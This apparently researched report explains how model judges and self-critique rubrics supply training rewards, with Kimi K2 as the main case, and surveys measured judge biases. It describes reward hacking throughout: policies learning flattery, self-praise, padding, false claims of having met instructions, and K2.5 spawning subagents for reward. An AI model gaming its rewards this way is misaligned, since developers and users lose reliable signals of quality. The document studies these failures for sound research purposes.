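# Self-critique reward models: judge bias and reward hacking when a model compares its own answers against a rubric

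## How model judges came to supply training rewards

Developers train language models partly with rewards, which are numerical scores for their answers. Training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. With a self-critique reward, the model scores its own answers against written criteria. Developers use such rewards for tasks whose results no program can check.

Suppose a woman asks a model for advice. She has an offer of a better job in another city, her father has just fallen ill, and she must reply by Friday. The model produces two answers. One sympathises with her and lists considerations on both sides, in six paragraphs under headings. The other, three sentences long, tells her to ask the employer for two more weeks, find out what care her brother can give, and then decide. The question has no answer key, so a second model, or the same one under a different prompt, judges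 which answer is better using some criteria. Its verdict becomes the training signal. If the judge tends to pick longer answers because they are long, training will teach the model to write longer answers.

### Policy, rollout and reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. Formally, it is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x, and a rollout is one answer sampled from it. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to increase the expected reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of the reward from the optimiser. The source determines what counts as good, while the optimiser determines how rollouts are compared with a baseline and how far the policy may move in one update.

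The usual optimiser in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples K answers, collects their rewards r_1 to r_K, and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO makes answers that score above their group's mean more probable and those that score below it less probable. Clipping limits how much one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, commonly needs a second network about as large as the policy to estimate the baseline, which GRPO calculates from the group's scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question when it trained its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Because the formula subtracts the mean, only differences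 within a group count, so a judge that gives every answer two points too many doesn't change the update.

### Where checking runs out

A verifiable reward comes from a check with a definite result, such as a unit test or a known final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, only on rewards of this kind, one for a correct result and one for the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Good writing does not earn a wrong answer the reward for correctness, which helps explain why the earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

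Requests for advice, creative writing and open-ended dialogue have several good answers, and which is best depends on the context and the person asking. The older way to train models on such tasks is to use a learned scalar reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a network that assigns each answer a score s, so that the probability of preferring A to B is a logistic function of s_A − s_B (the Bradley–Terry model). The network then outputs a single score for any new answer, without an explanation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models overfit to response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need large numbers of comparisons.

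### Judges, and two ways of asking them

A judge is a language model that grades or compares answers; papers also call it a verifier, grader or evaluator. It can follow instructions in its prompt, so a developer can change the grading standard by editing the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, first introduced written principles for language models. People wrote these principles by hand to guide models in constructing safe training data. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that explicit criteria were used mainly for evaluation up to 2023 and only afterwards as optimisation targets.

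Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human annotator with a model, which makes labels considerably cheaper but introduces the model's own errors. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, name two of them. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer is in a certain place in the prompt, and self-preference is its tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Both are forms of judge bias, in which a feature that does not make an answer better systematically affects the verdict.

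In pointwise grading, a judge scores one answer at a time, on an absolute scale or a checklist. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A pointwise score can go straight into the GRPO formula, but many answers will tie on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10. A pairwise comparison forces the judge to distinguish between two answers, but it doesn't give either one a score, and comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. Some methods therefore compare every answer in the group with a single anchor answer from the same group.

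This report also distinguishes the training judge from the reference judge. The training judge supplies the verdicts that the policy learns from. The reference judge, which is stronger or at least independent, only measures the result. Its verdicts are more reliable than the training judge's, but it is also a model, so they are not ground truth.

### Judges that write before they score

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University sort reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs a number, a semi-scalar model outputs a written critique and a number, and a generative reward model outputs only text, from which a program extracts the scores. Writing the critique first lets the judge reason before scoring. It also makes repeated sampling worthwhile, because each critique may lead to a different score and one can add the scores up, whereas a scalar model generally returns the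 same number each time.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether written principles help a judge. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8 with a filtered set that kept only principles leading to correct verdicts. Gemma-2-27B, a smaller open model, scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 under the same conditions. On a second test, of instruction following, both models did slightly worse with their own principles than with none. The researchers conclude that self-generated principles "barely improve performance", which understates Gemma's gain from its own principles on the chat comparisons but fits the other three results. Filtering required knowing the correct verdicts, so the experiment shows that good principles exist, but not that an untrained judge can find them.

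Their method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, trains the judge to find them. For each prompt and its candidate answers, the judge writes principles suited to the case, critiques the answers under those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, the researchers sample many such judgments, discard those that disagree with a known preference, drop the cases the model always gets right, and fine-tune the model on the rest. In the second stage, they train the judge with GRPO. When there are several answers, the judge earns +1 if it gives the known best answer a strictly higher score than all the others, and −1 otherwise. The judge therefore learns from a verifiable reward even when the task it judges has none. But the known preferences come from a labeled data set, so the judge can learn whatever tastes shaped the labels.

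In use, the method shuffles the answers to counter position bias, samples several judgments, each with its own principles, and sums the scores.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge is told to apply. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall verdict, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues' principles amount to a rubric that the judge writes while judging. Gunjal and colleagues instead had a strong model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for every training prompt in advance, usually with access to a reference answer, and then kept it fixed.

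If c_j is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

r(x, y) = (sum of w_j · c_j) / (sum of w_j).

Suppose the rubric for the job offer has an essential item with weight 1.0 (the answer suggests asking for more time), an important one with weight 0.7 (it raises who would care for the father) and an optional one with weight 0.3 (it acknowledges her worry). The short answer meets the first two and earns 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. A verifiable reward is the special case where the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. In a second variant, which did best overall, the judge sees the whole list, weighs the items itself and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

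The experiments used a policy of 7 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main runs the second variant improved on a plain 1–10 grade by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. A further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations separates the ingredients:

| What the judge had during training | Score on HealthBench |
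|---|---|
| The answer alone, graded 1–10 | 23.9% |
| A reference answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric by human authors | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer without a rubric already produced about two thirds of the total gain. A single list of generic criteria for all prompts, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the requirements and common errors that generic criteria miss.

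GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished policies on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned this judge's preferences would have scored well on the test for the same reason as in training. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is smaller, at up to 7%, but a judge's preferences about prose are unlikely to explain it.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a model to write long research answers with citations, also uses prompt-specific rubrics and lists lower susceptibility to judge bias among their advantages. The argument is partly convincing, because a judge has less discretion in deciding whether an answer mentions asking for more time than in deciding whether the answer is good. But someone still has to choose the rubric items, and a model still decides whether the answer satisfies them.

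### Why a small error matters under optimisation

Let J(x, y) be the judge's score for answer y to prompt x. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split it into three parts:

J(x, y) = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. In the equation, the average bias in the policy's answers grows while their average true quality stays the same or falls. Separating true quality from bias is an idealisation, because nobody can observe true quality directly and a feature such as length may reflect useful content in one answer and padding in another.

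If a judge adds half a point whenever an answer opens with a compliment, it can still compare two models correctly when both do this equally often. If each does it in one answer out of twenty, both averages rise by 0.025 and the difference between them is unchanged. In training, the same bias changes how the model answers. If one of eight equally good answers to a prompt opens with a compliment, the GRPO formula gives that answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the compliment becomes more probable. A bonus of a twentieth of a point would give exactly the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. In real groups, noise and differences in quality dilute the effect, but the bias, unlike noise, rewards the same feature on every prompt.

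Pan and colleagues add another reason. As the policy changes, its texts become less like those used to fit the reward model, which must then extrapolate. The reward model's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of how well it will score answers the policy learns to write later.

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then at OpenAI. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements that they needed, so a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then they optimised policies against the proxies. They measured how far each policy had moved by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, the gold score under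 reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve rises, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early: it did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of noise alone. If true quality is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score still brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) of a point in quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Average quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A falling gold score requires another kind of noise or errors that optimisation can exploit, and a systematic bias is the obvious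 candidate. The gold standard in this study was itself a reward model, so the curve shows two reward models diverging and doesn't establish when human readers would have noticed a drop in quality.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for the falling part of the curve. The term is therefore narrower than reward hacking as defined above, which also covers a stall. The paper also points to the same inverted U in methods that optimise on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

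When DeepSeek's engineers trained R1, they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because these "are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". For general requests, they used a safety model and a helpfulness model, and trained the latter on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3. They asked for each verdict four times with the answers in random order, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Even so, they used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because more steps might lead to hacking. A plot in the supplement shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The engineers interpreted this as reward hacking, but it could also be interference between tasks, since programming skill may decline while a model trains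 on being helpful. Only an independent measure of helpfulness would distinguish the two explanations.

DeepSeek has since come to rely much more on model judges for open-ended tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify and prepared training data with rubrics instead. The policy now serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. Models had already graded their own answers in earlier work on self-rewarding models and in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. A policy acting as a judge is called the critic, and the reward derived from its verdicts is the self-critique reward. The network that produces the bias term in J is therefore also being trained to raise J. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scoring as "highly robust", but the paragraph containing that claim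 reports no measurement of robustness.

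## How Kimi K2 grades its own answers

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight language model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the self-critique reward in enough detail to follow the training step by step and includes some of the critic's criteria.

Moonshot trained K2 on two kinds of task in the same reinforcement learning stage. Mathematics, logic puzzles and programming tasks had known answers or unit tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared pairs of its own answers, and Moonshot turned these judgments into rewards. Moonshot calls this method the Self-Critique Rubric Reward. It is meant to improve helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning, factuality and safety.

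### From preference data to a ranking

A model needs some skill at judging answers before its judgments are useful for training. K2 learned to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference data sets during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. Its first standard of quality therefore came from whoever labelled the preferred answers. Moonshot does not name the data sets or report how often K2's judgments agreed with people's.

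In each round of reinforcement learning, the current policy samples several answers to a prompt. The critic compares them in pairs under the rubrics and ranks the whole group. The optimiser then makes the highly ranked answers more probable.

Suppose K2 writes four answers, A to D, for the woman with the job offer, which makes six pairs to compare. If the critic prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D, the answers have three, two, one and no wins, which gives a clear ranking. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the preferences form a cycle and there is no clear ranking. *Kimi K2* doesn't give a rule for such cycles or specify whether the critic compares every pair.

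For creative writing and complex reasoning, the engineers sampled at a high temperature early in training and lowered it later. A high temperature makes less probable wording more frequent, and they wanted the policy to explore. The variety probably helps the critic too, since it can rank four nearly identical answers only by trivial differences.

### The three sets of rubrics

The core rubrics express what Moonshot considers the basic values of its assistant. There are three:

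- Clarity and relevance favours an answer that is short but fully covers what the user wants, in brief paragraphs or compact lists. Where the user expects a choice, the answer should make one.
- Conversational fluency and engagement favours coherent, natural dialogue with relevant observations, a fitting tone and sparing use of follow-up questions.
- Objective and grounded interaction favours attention to the task. It counts against flattery, and also against remarks about the question itself, such as how unusual it is.

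The first criterion counters a preference for length. In the job example it favours the three-sentence answer, which recommends a course of action, over the six paragraphs under headings. But the longer answer is more sympathetic, and the fluency criterion mentions an empathetic tone. The third criterion hardly separates them, because sympathy isn't flattery. So the rubrics narrow the critic's discretion, but the result still depends on how the critic weighs the criteria.

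None of the three criteria covers whether the answer is true, although factuality is among the stated aims. "Grounded" here refers to tone. Moonshot trained a separate faithfulness judge to find sentences that make factual claims without support in the context. That judge can catch an invented detail in a summary of a document, but it may be less able to catch a false statement about notice periods that the policy makes from memory.

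Moonshot introduced the prescriptive rubrics, which are prohibitions, to eliminate reward hacking. *Kimi K2* lists two. The first prohibits opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question. The second prohibits any sentence or clause explaining why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request, though the answer may describe its own content. For example, an answer may say "the plan has two parts" but not "this plan addresses all your concerns."

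Moonshot doesn't describe the training runs that led to these rules, but their wording suggests the reasons. Opening praise fits almost any prompt, so if the critic preferred it even slightly, the model could raise its scores on almost every prompt by adding it. The second rule covers answers that state they have met the user's request. A critic that reads "this addresses all your concerns" may treat the statement as evidence instead of checking. For a related problem in its instruction-following tasks, Moonshot added a "hack-check" layer to detect answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The rubric goes further and prohibits even true claims of this kind, so the critic doesn't have to verify them.

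Both rules are narrow enough to apply consistently, but their narrowness also leaves gaps. The first rule doesn't cover a compliment in the second paragraph, so the critic must judge it under the core criterion on flattery, which allows more discretion. The printed list may also be incomplete. In the same appendix, Moonshot warns that the rubrics can make K2 sound overconfident and attributes this partly to a ban on hedging, which neither printed rule contains.

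Moonshot's data team wrote the third set of rubrics by hand for particular kinds of instruction. The report gives no examples, but a rubric for the job offer might include whether the answer suggests asking for more time. This set could matter more than its brief mention suggests, because Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one generic list. It is unknown how many of K2's training prompts had a human-written rubric.

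The engineers can mark some criteria as mandatory. K2 may weigh the rest "against its internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has from earlier training. This is useful when a criterion doesn't suit the request. If a user asks for forty café names, a critic that mechanically penalised long lists would rank the best answer last. But it also allows unwritten preferences to affect the rankings. Two critics with identical rubrics and different priors would produce different rewards, so reading the rubrics is not enough to know what the policy is being trained towards.

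### From the ranking to an update

For each prompt x, the engineers sample K answers y_1 to y_K from the previous version of the policy, π_old. They then adjust the new version, π_θ, to minimise

L(θ) = average over prompts of (1/K) · Σ_i [ r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ) ]².

Here r(x, y_i) is the reward of answer i, r̄(x) is the mean reward of the group, and τ is a positive constant. The logarithm is zero when the new policy gives an answer the same probability as the old one, positive when it gives it more and negative when it gives it less. The square penalises any mismatch between how much better than average an answer was and how much more probable it has become. For a single answer the mismatch disappears when

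π_θ / π_old = exp((r − r̄) / τ).

Suppose the four answers to the job question receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the mean is 1/2. With τ = 1, the objective moves the best answer's probability towards 1.65 times its old value and the worst answer's towards 0.61 times. The targets for the middle two are 1.18 and 0.85 times. With τ = 2, the targets for the best and worst are closer to 1, at 1.28 and 0.78 times, so a larger τ means smaller steps.

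The formula has a simple origin. Suppose one looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus τ times its KL divergence from π_old. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

τ · log(π_θ / π_old) = r − τ · log Z.

K2's objective uses the group's mean reward in place of τ · log Z. In the example with τ = 1, estimating τ · log Z from the four rewards gives 0.57, while their mean is 0.50. The difference shrinks as τ grows.

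The KL term in this derivation is measured from the previous round's policy, so it limits how much the policy changes in each round but not in total. If a rare kind of answer ranks first every round and its probability rises by a factor of 1.65 each time, it becomes about 150 times as probable after ten rounds. Moonshot also added a loss that trains the policy to keep imitating a hand-selected set of good examples. That loss doesn't depend on the critic, so it may reduce some of the drift that the critic's preferences cause.

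*Kimi K2* does not explain how a rank becomes the number r. The omission matters because K2's objective, unlike GRPO's, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the scale of r directly affects the size of the update. That scale also affects how strongly open-ended prompts influence the policy compared with mathematics problems, since both contribute to the same objective.

The conversion could also magnify a small bias, as GRPO's formula does with the compliment among eight equally good answers. If a critic with a slight but consistent preference for compliments ranks four equally good answers, the one with a compliment comes first every time. With the evenly spaced rewards used above, it earns 1 against a mean of 0.5, the same as if it were far better than the others. Evenly spaced rewards would therefore remove the protection that K2's objective gets from not dividing by the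 standard deviation.

### A cap on length

Reinforcement learning often makes answers longer. Moonshot accepts this for complex reasoning, where extra text can improve the result, but considers the extra length hard to justify on other tasks. It therefore limits the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each answer according to the type of task, and it cuts off and penalizes any answer that exceeds the limit.

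The penalty doesn't apply to answers within the token budget. If the budget for advice were 500 tokens, a critic biased toward length could still rank a 480-token answer above a 150-token one. The budget limits how much this bias can lengthen the policy's answers, but within it, only the clarity criterion counteracts the bias. According to Moonshot, the method makes K2 considerably more token-efficient, but the report gives neither measurements of the effect nor the budgets.

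### Updating the critic on tasks with known results

During reinforcement learning, the engineers keep updating the critic using the policy's rollouts on prompts from the verifiable tasks. They don't specify the loss function, but a simple version could work as follows. The policy would write two programs for the same problem, one that passes the unit tests and one that fails. The critic would choose between them without access to the test results, and the update would make the correct choice more likely.

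Moonshot claims that this "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", so that progress on tasks with a definite result also improves the critic's judgments on tasks without one. The report doesn't test this claim separately.

There are reasons to expect some benefit from training the critic on verifiable tasks. The rollouts come from the current policy, so the critic trains on that policy's current writing. This helps with the problem Pan and colleagues describe, where a reward model must judge texts unlike those it learned from. Some skills could also carry over, such as reading an answer to the end, noticing a contradiction or checking a stated condition. If an answer tells the woman to wait until Monday when she has to reply by Friday, a critic trained to find errors may notice. Verifiable tasks also include wrong solutions written in confident prose, so training corrects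 a critic that judges answers by their confidence.

But a critic that gets better at checking mathematics may not get better at judging tone or candour. Suppose it has a mild bias toward flattering answers. On a programming problem, it can find the bug and reach the right verdict, so the bias never causes an error that training could correct. Two answers to the job question may contain no bug at all, and then the bias can decide between them. A good adviser might tell the woman that she seems to have made up her mind already and is looking for permission. Unit tests can't train the critic to prefer that answer to a more pleasant one.

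Training on verifiable tasks could even strengthen a bias. For example, if longer solutions to hard problems are more often correct, the critic can improve its accuracy by favouring length. Experiments would have to show whether it then also favours length in letters and advice, which might depend on how easily it distinguishes those prompts from verifiable ones.

Moonshot's claim is somewhat stronger because its verifiable tasks go beyond mathematics and code. In the instruction-following tasks, a program checks requirements on length and style, which are closer to ordinary writing. But models judge other tasks in the same collection. One judges whether responses follow instructions that need more interpretation, the faithfulness judge scores factual support, and a third decides whether an adversarial prompt got past K2's safety training. *Kimi K2* doesn't specify which tasks are used to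 update the critic. If these are included, the critic learns partly from other judges, including their mistakes.

To test whether updating the critic helps, the engineers could train one policy with a critic that stays fixed after supervised fine-tuning and another with the updated critic, then ask people to compare the results blind on advice and creative writing. A test that needs less compute would give the critic pairs of answers that differ only in length or in whether they include a compliment, before and after its updates on verifiable tasks. The report includes neither experiment, and it has no training run without the self-critique reward, so readers can't tell how much any part of the mechanism contributed.

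*Kimi K2* refers to a "K2 actor" and a "K2 critic" and says that the model evaluates its own outputs, but it does not specify whether the actor (the policy) and the critic share parameters once reinforcement learning begins. If they do, every update to the policy also changes the critic, including updates that result from the critic's own verdicts. If they don't, the engineers could freeze or replace the critic. Both start from the same model, so self-preference is possible either way.

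### Model judges and human voters

The most striking result for open-ended writing comes from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Moonshot compared K2 with other models of mid-2025, all without extended reasoning:

| Model | Win rate, creative writing | Win rate, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.5% | 59.7% |
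| GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 59.8% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 59.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 51.6% |

K2 leads by 12 points on creative writing but trails Claude Opus 4 by 5 on hard prompts. One would expect K2's largest advantage to be in creative writing whether the self-critique reward taught it to write better or to write in a way that appeals to model judges. K2's critic and the benchmark's judge are both language models and may share preferences, so the 85.0% creative writing score is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

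Moonshot also built a Chinese benchmark from real user queries and restricted access to the data to prevent overfitting. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, tied 17.6% and lost 17.0%. It won 64.6% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% against DeepSeek-V3. Restricting access doesn't remove bias in the judging, and Moonshot does not state whether people or a model chose the winners.

On the LMSYS Arena, users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-source models, with more than 3,000 votes. These votes are better evidence that people liked K2's answers, and they make it hard to argue that K2 had merely learned to please model judges. Still, the ranking reflects the whole model, including its pre-training and coding ability, and voters may have stylistic preferences. A win rate estimated from 3,000 independent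 votes has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so models with adjacent ranks could easily be in the wrong order. The ranking also covers all kinds of prompts, and *Kimi K2* gives no separate human result for creative writing to compare with the 85.0%.

### From K2 to K2.5 and K3

*Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes the next version of the system, which also processes images and video. Moonshot now applies generative reward models to agents that write code, search for information or produce finished artefacts such as designs, as well as to conversation. The criteria now include the right level of detail, strict adherence to instructions and the appearance of the product.

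Where software can check the result, the generative reward model supplements that check. A coding agent's program must pass its tests, and the judge then makes finer distinctions, such as how helpful the result is to the user. This can limit the damage from judge bias if the combined reward always ranks a working program above a broken one, because an agreeable explanation then can't make up for a failed test. The explanation can still determine which of two working programs scores higher, and a request such as the job question has no test to pass.

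To counter reward hacking and overfitting to one set of preferences, the K2.5 engineers use several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks. The benefit depends on how they assign the rubrics. Suppose a trick earns 0.4 extra points under one rubric and nothing under three others. If the same kind of prompt is graded under all four equally often, the average bonus falls to 0.1, and the policy gains relatively more from an honest improvement that counts under every rubric. If each kind of task has only its own rubric, the policy can learn a separate trick for each. Neither arrangement averages out the judge's own preferences, which affect its grading under every rubric.

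The engineers use Kimi K2 as the verifier for one group of tasks, synthetic visual puzzles. An older model can stay fixed while the policy it judges changes. This avoids the feedback of the closed loop, but it also gives the policy more time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

K2.5's training also produced a case of reward hacking that didn't involve a judge of style. The model can divide a task among several subagents, but it tended to do everything alone, so the engineers rewarded it for creating subagents. It could then earn the reward by creating many of them without dividing the work usefully. The engineers added a reward for completed subtasks and gradually reduced the weight of both auxiliary rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the overall result. This solution requires some other measure of the overall result. On open-ended requests, that measure is usually the judge's verdict,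 so the verdict can't be phased out in the same way.

The objective also changed. It still subtracts the group mean from each reward and penalises distance from the previous policy, but it now works token by token and excludes the reward signal for any token whose probability has shifted too far. The engineers did this for stability, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

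The engineers also revised the token budget. Models trained under a strict limit had learned to stop reasoning early, even when they later had more room, so the new method, Toggle, alternates between phases with and without a limit. The engineers calculate the budget from the lengths of correct answers, and in the limited phase they apply it only to problems where the model's average accuracy is above a threshold. On K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, Toggle reduced output by 25 to 30% with little loss of performance. Because the budget depends on correct answers, which advice and fiction don't have, this result is not evidence about verbosity in open-ended writing.

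*Kimi K3* (2026), which Moonshot published in July, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The abstract presents reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding domains, at several levels of reasoning effort, as a main feature of post-training, but it does not identify the source of the reward in the general domain. According to Diogenes / Oratis's notes on *Kimi K3*, the engineers first used reinforcement learning to train nine expert models that differ in domain and reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. In this kind of distillation, the student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the experts assign to them. If a model judge supplied the rewards for the general experts, the final model could acquire the judge's preferences from them even if the judge never graded its answers.

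## Why model judges favour certain styles

Moonshot's two published prohibitions are against opening compliments and self-praise, both of which can sway a judge without making an answer better. Length, formatting, emotional tone and appeals to authority can have the same effect. All of these are features of the answer itself, unlike the order in which the judge sees the answers.

A plain reply to the woman with the job offer might be, "Ask the employer for two more weeks. Find out what care your brother can give. Then decide." Each version below gives the same advice and adds one feature.

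| Added feature | Answer with the same advice |
|---|---|
| Length | "The first step is to ask the employer for two more weeks, since that would give you more time. The next step is to find out what care your brother can give, so that you know how much he can help. After these two steps, you can decide." |
| Formatting | "**Next steps:** (1) **Ask** the employer for two more weeks. (2) **Find out** what care your brother can give. (3) **Decide.**" |
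| Emotional tone | "Sadly, you will have to ask the employer for two more weeks. Find out, painful as it is, what care your brother can give. Then, with a heavy heart, decide." |
| Flattery | "What a thoughtful question! Ask the employer for two more weeks. Find out what care your brother can give. Then decide." |
| Authority | "Ask the employer for two more weeks. Find out what care your brother can give. Then decide (Harlow, 2016, p. 88)." The source is invented. |
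| Self-praise | "Ask the employer for two more weeks. Find out what care your brother can give. Then decide. This is a clear and balanced plan." |

Zheng and colleagues began cataloguing judge biases in 2023, when they described judges' preferences for answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own outputs. In 2024, Ye and colleagues collected twelve biases in a benchmark, CALM. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of CALM's tests on current models.

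### How a test isolates style

Researchers measure a style bias by taking two answers, one known to be better, changing one feature of style, and having the judge compare them again. If the verdict changes but the content hasn't, that feature may be the reason.

Another model usually rewrites the answers, so the test depends on that model's instructions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o made the worse answer about half again as long by adding redundant phrases and restating points, without adding new facts. The instructions in *BiasScope* (2026) keep the final conclusion word for word but allow changes to the reasoning before it. That may be acceptable for an arithmetic problem, but reasoning is much of the content of advice, so a judge could have good reason to change its verdict if the reasoning changes.

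Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of this kind, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had labelled. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the stylistic feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the new versions, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the original human label. Two people checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found the intended feature in 95. In 97, they judged that the better answer was still better. However, the filter also removes pairs in which the added style led Gemini 2.5 Pro to prefer the worse answer, and these may be the most persuasive ones.

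The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts that were correct before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were correct before the change).

Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were correct before any style was added, to separate bias from error, by which they mean a wrong estimate of quality. A judge that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" to the right answer has failed to check the arithmetic. It would have been wrong without the added style, so the case is not evidence that style misled it.

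The BSR doesn't separate bias from chance. An unbiased judge that reversed one verdict in ten at random would still have a BSR of 10%. After the changes, Kimi K2 turned 437 correct verdicts into wrong ones but also turned 340 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

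Lukassen and colleagues therefore send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after a rewrite. If 26% change after a rewrite and 10% change on repetition, the excess is 16 percentage points. The correction matters even for recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received the same general prompts again.

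### Twelve biases and eighteen judges

Zhou and colleagues sort their twelve types of bias into four groups:

- Superficial quality covers length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), emotional tone, and concreteness, which means details such as numbers and technical terms.
- Context covers a claim that most people prefer one answer, and a phrase such as "wait, let me think" between the two answers, which makes the second look like a correction.
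- Presentation consists of position bias.
- Diversity covers statements of gender and race in an answer.

Self-praise is missing here and in CALM. The nearest type is assertiveness, which covers confidence in the advice ("undoubtedly, you should ask for more time") rather than praise for the answer itself ("this is a balanced plan"). The main reason to suspect that judges favour self-praise is still that Moonshot saw a need to prohibit it.

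The researchers tested eighteen judges. Seven were general language models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Four were language models that developers had fine-tuned for judging (JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Selene), and seven were scalar reward models, including two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. A selection of the results shows how much they differ:

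| Judge | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Emotional tone | Authority | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 22.2% |
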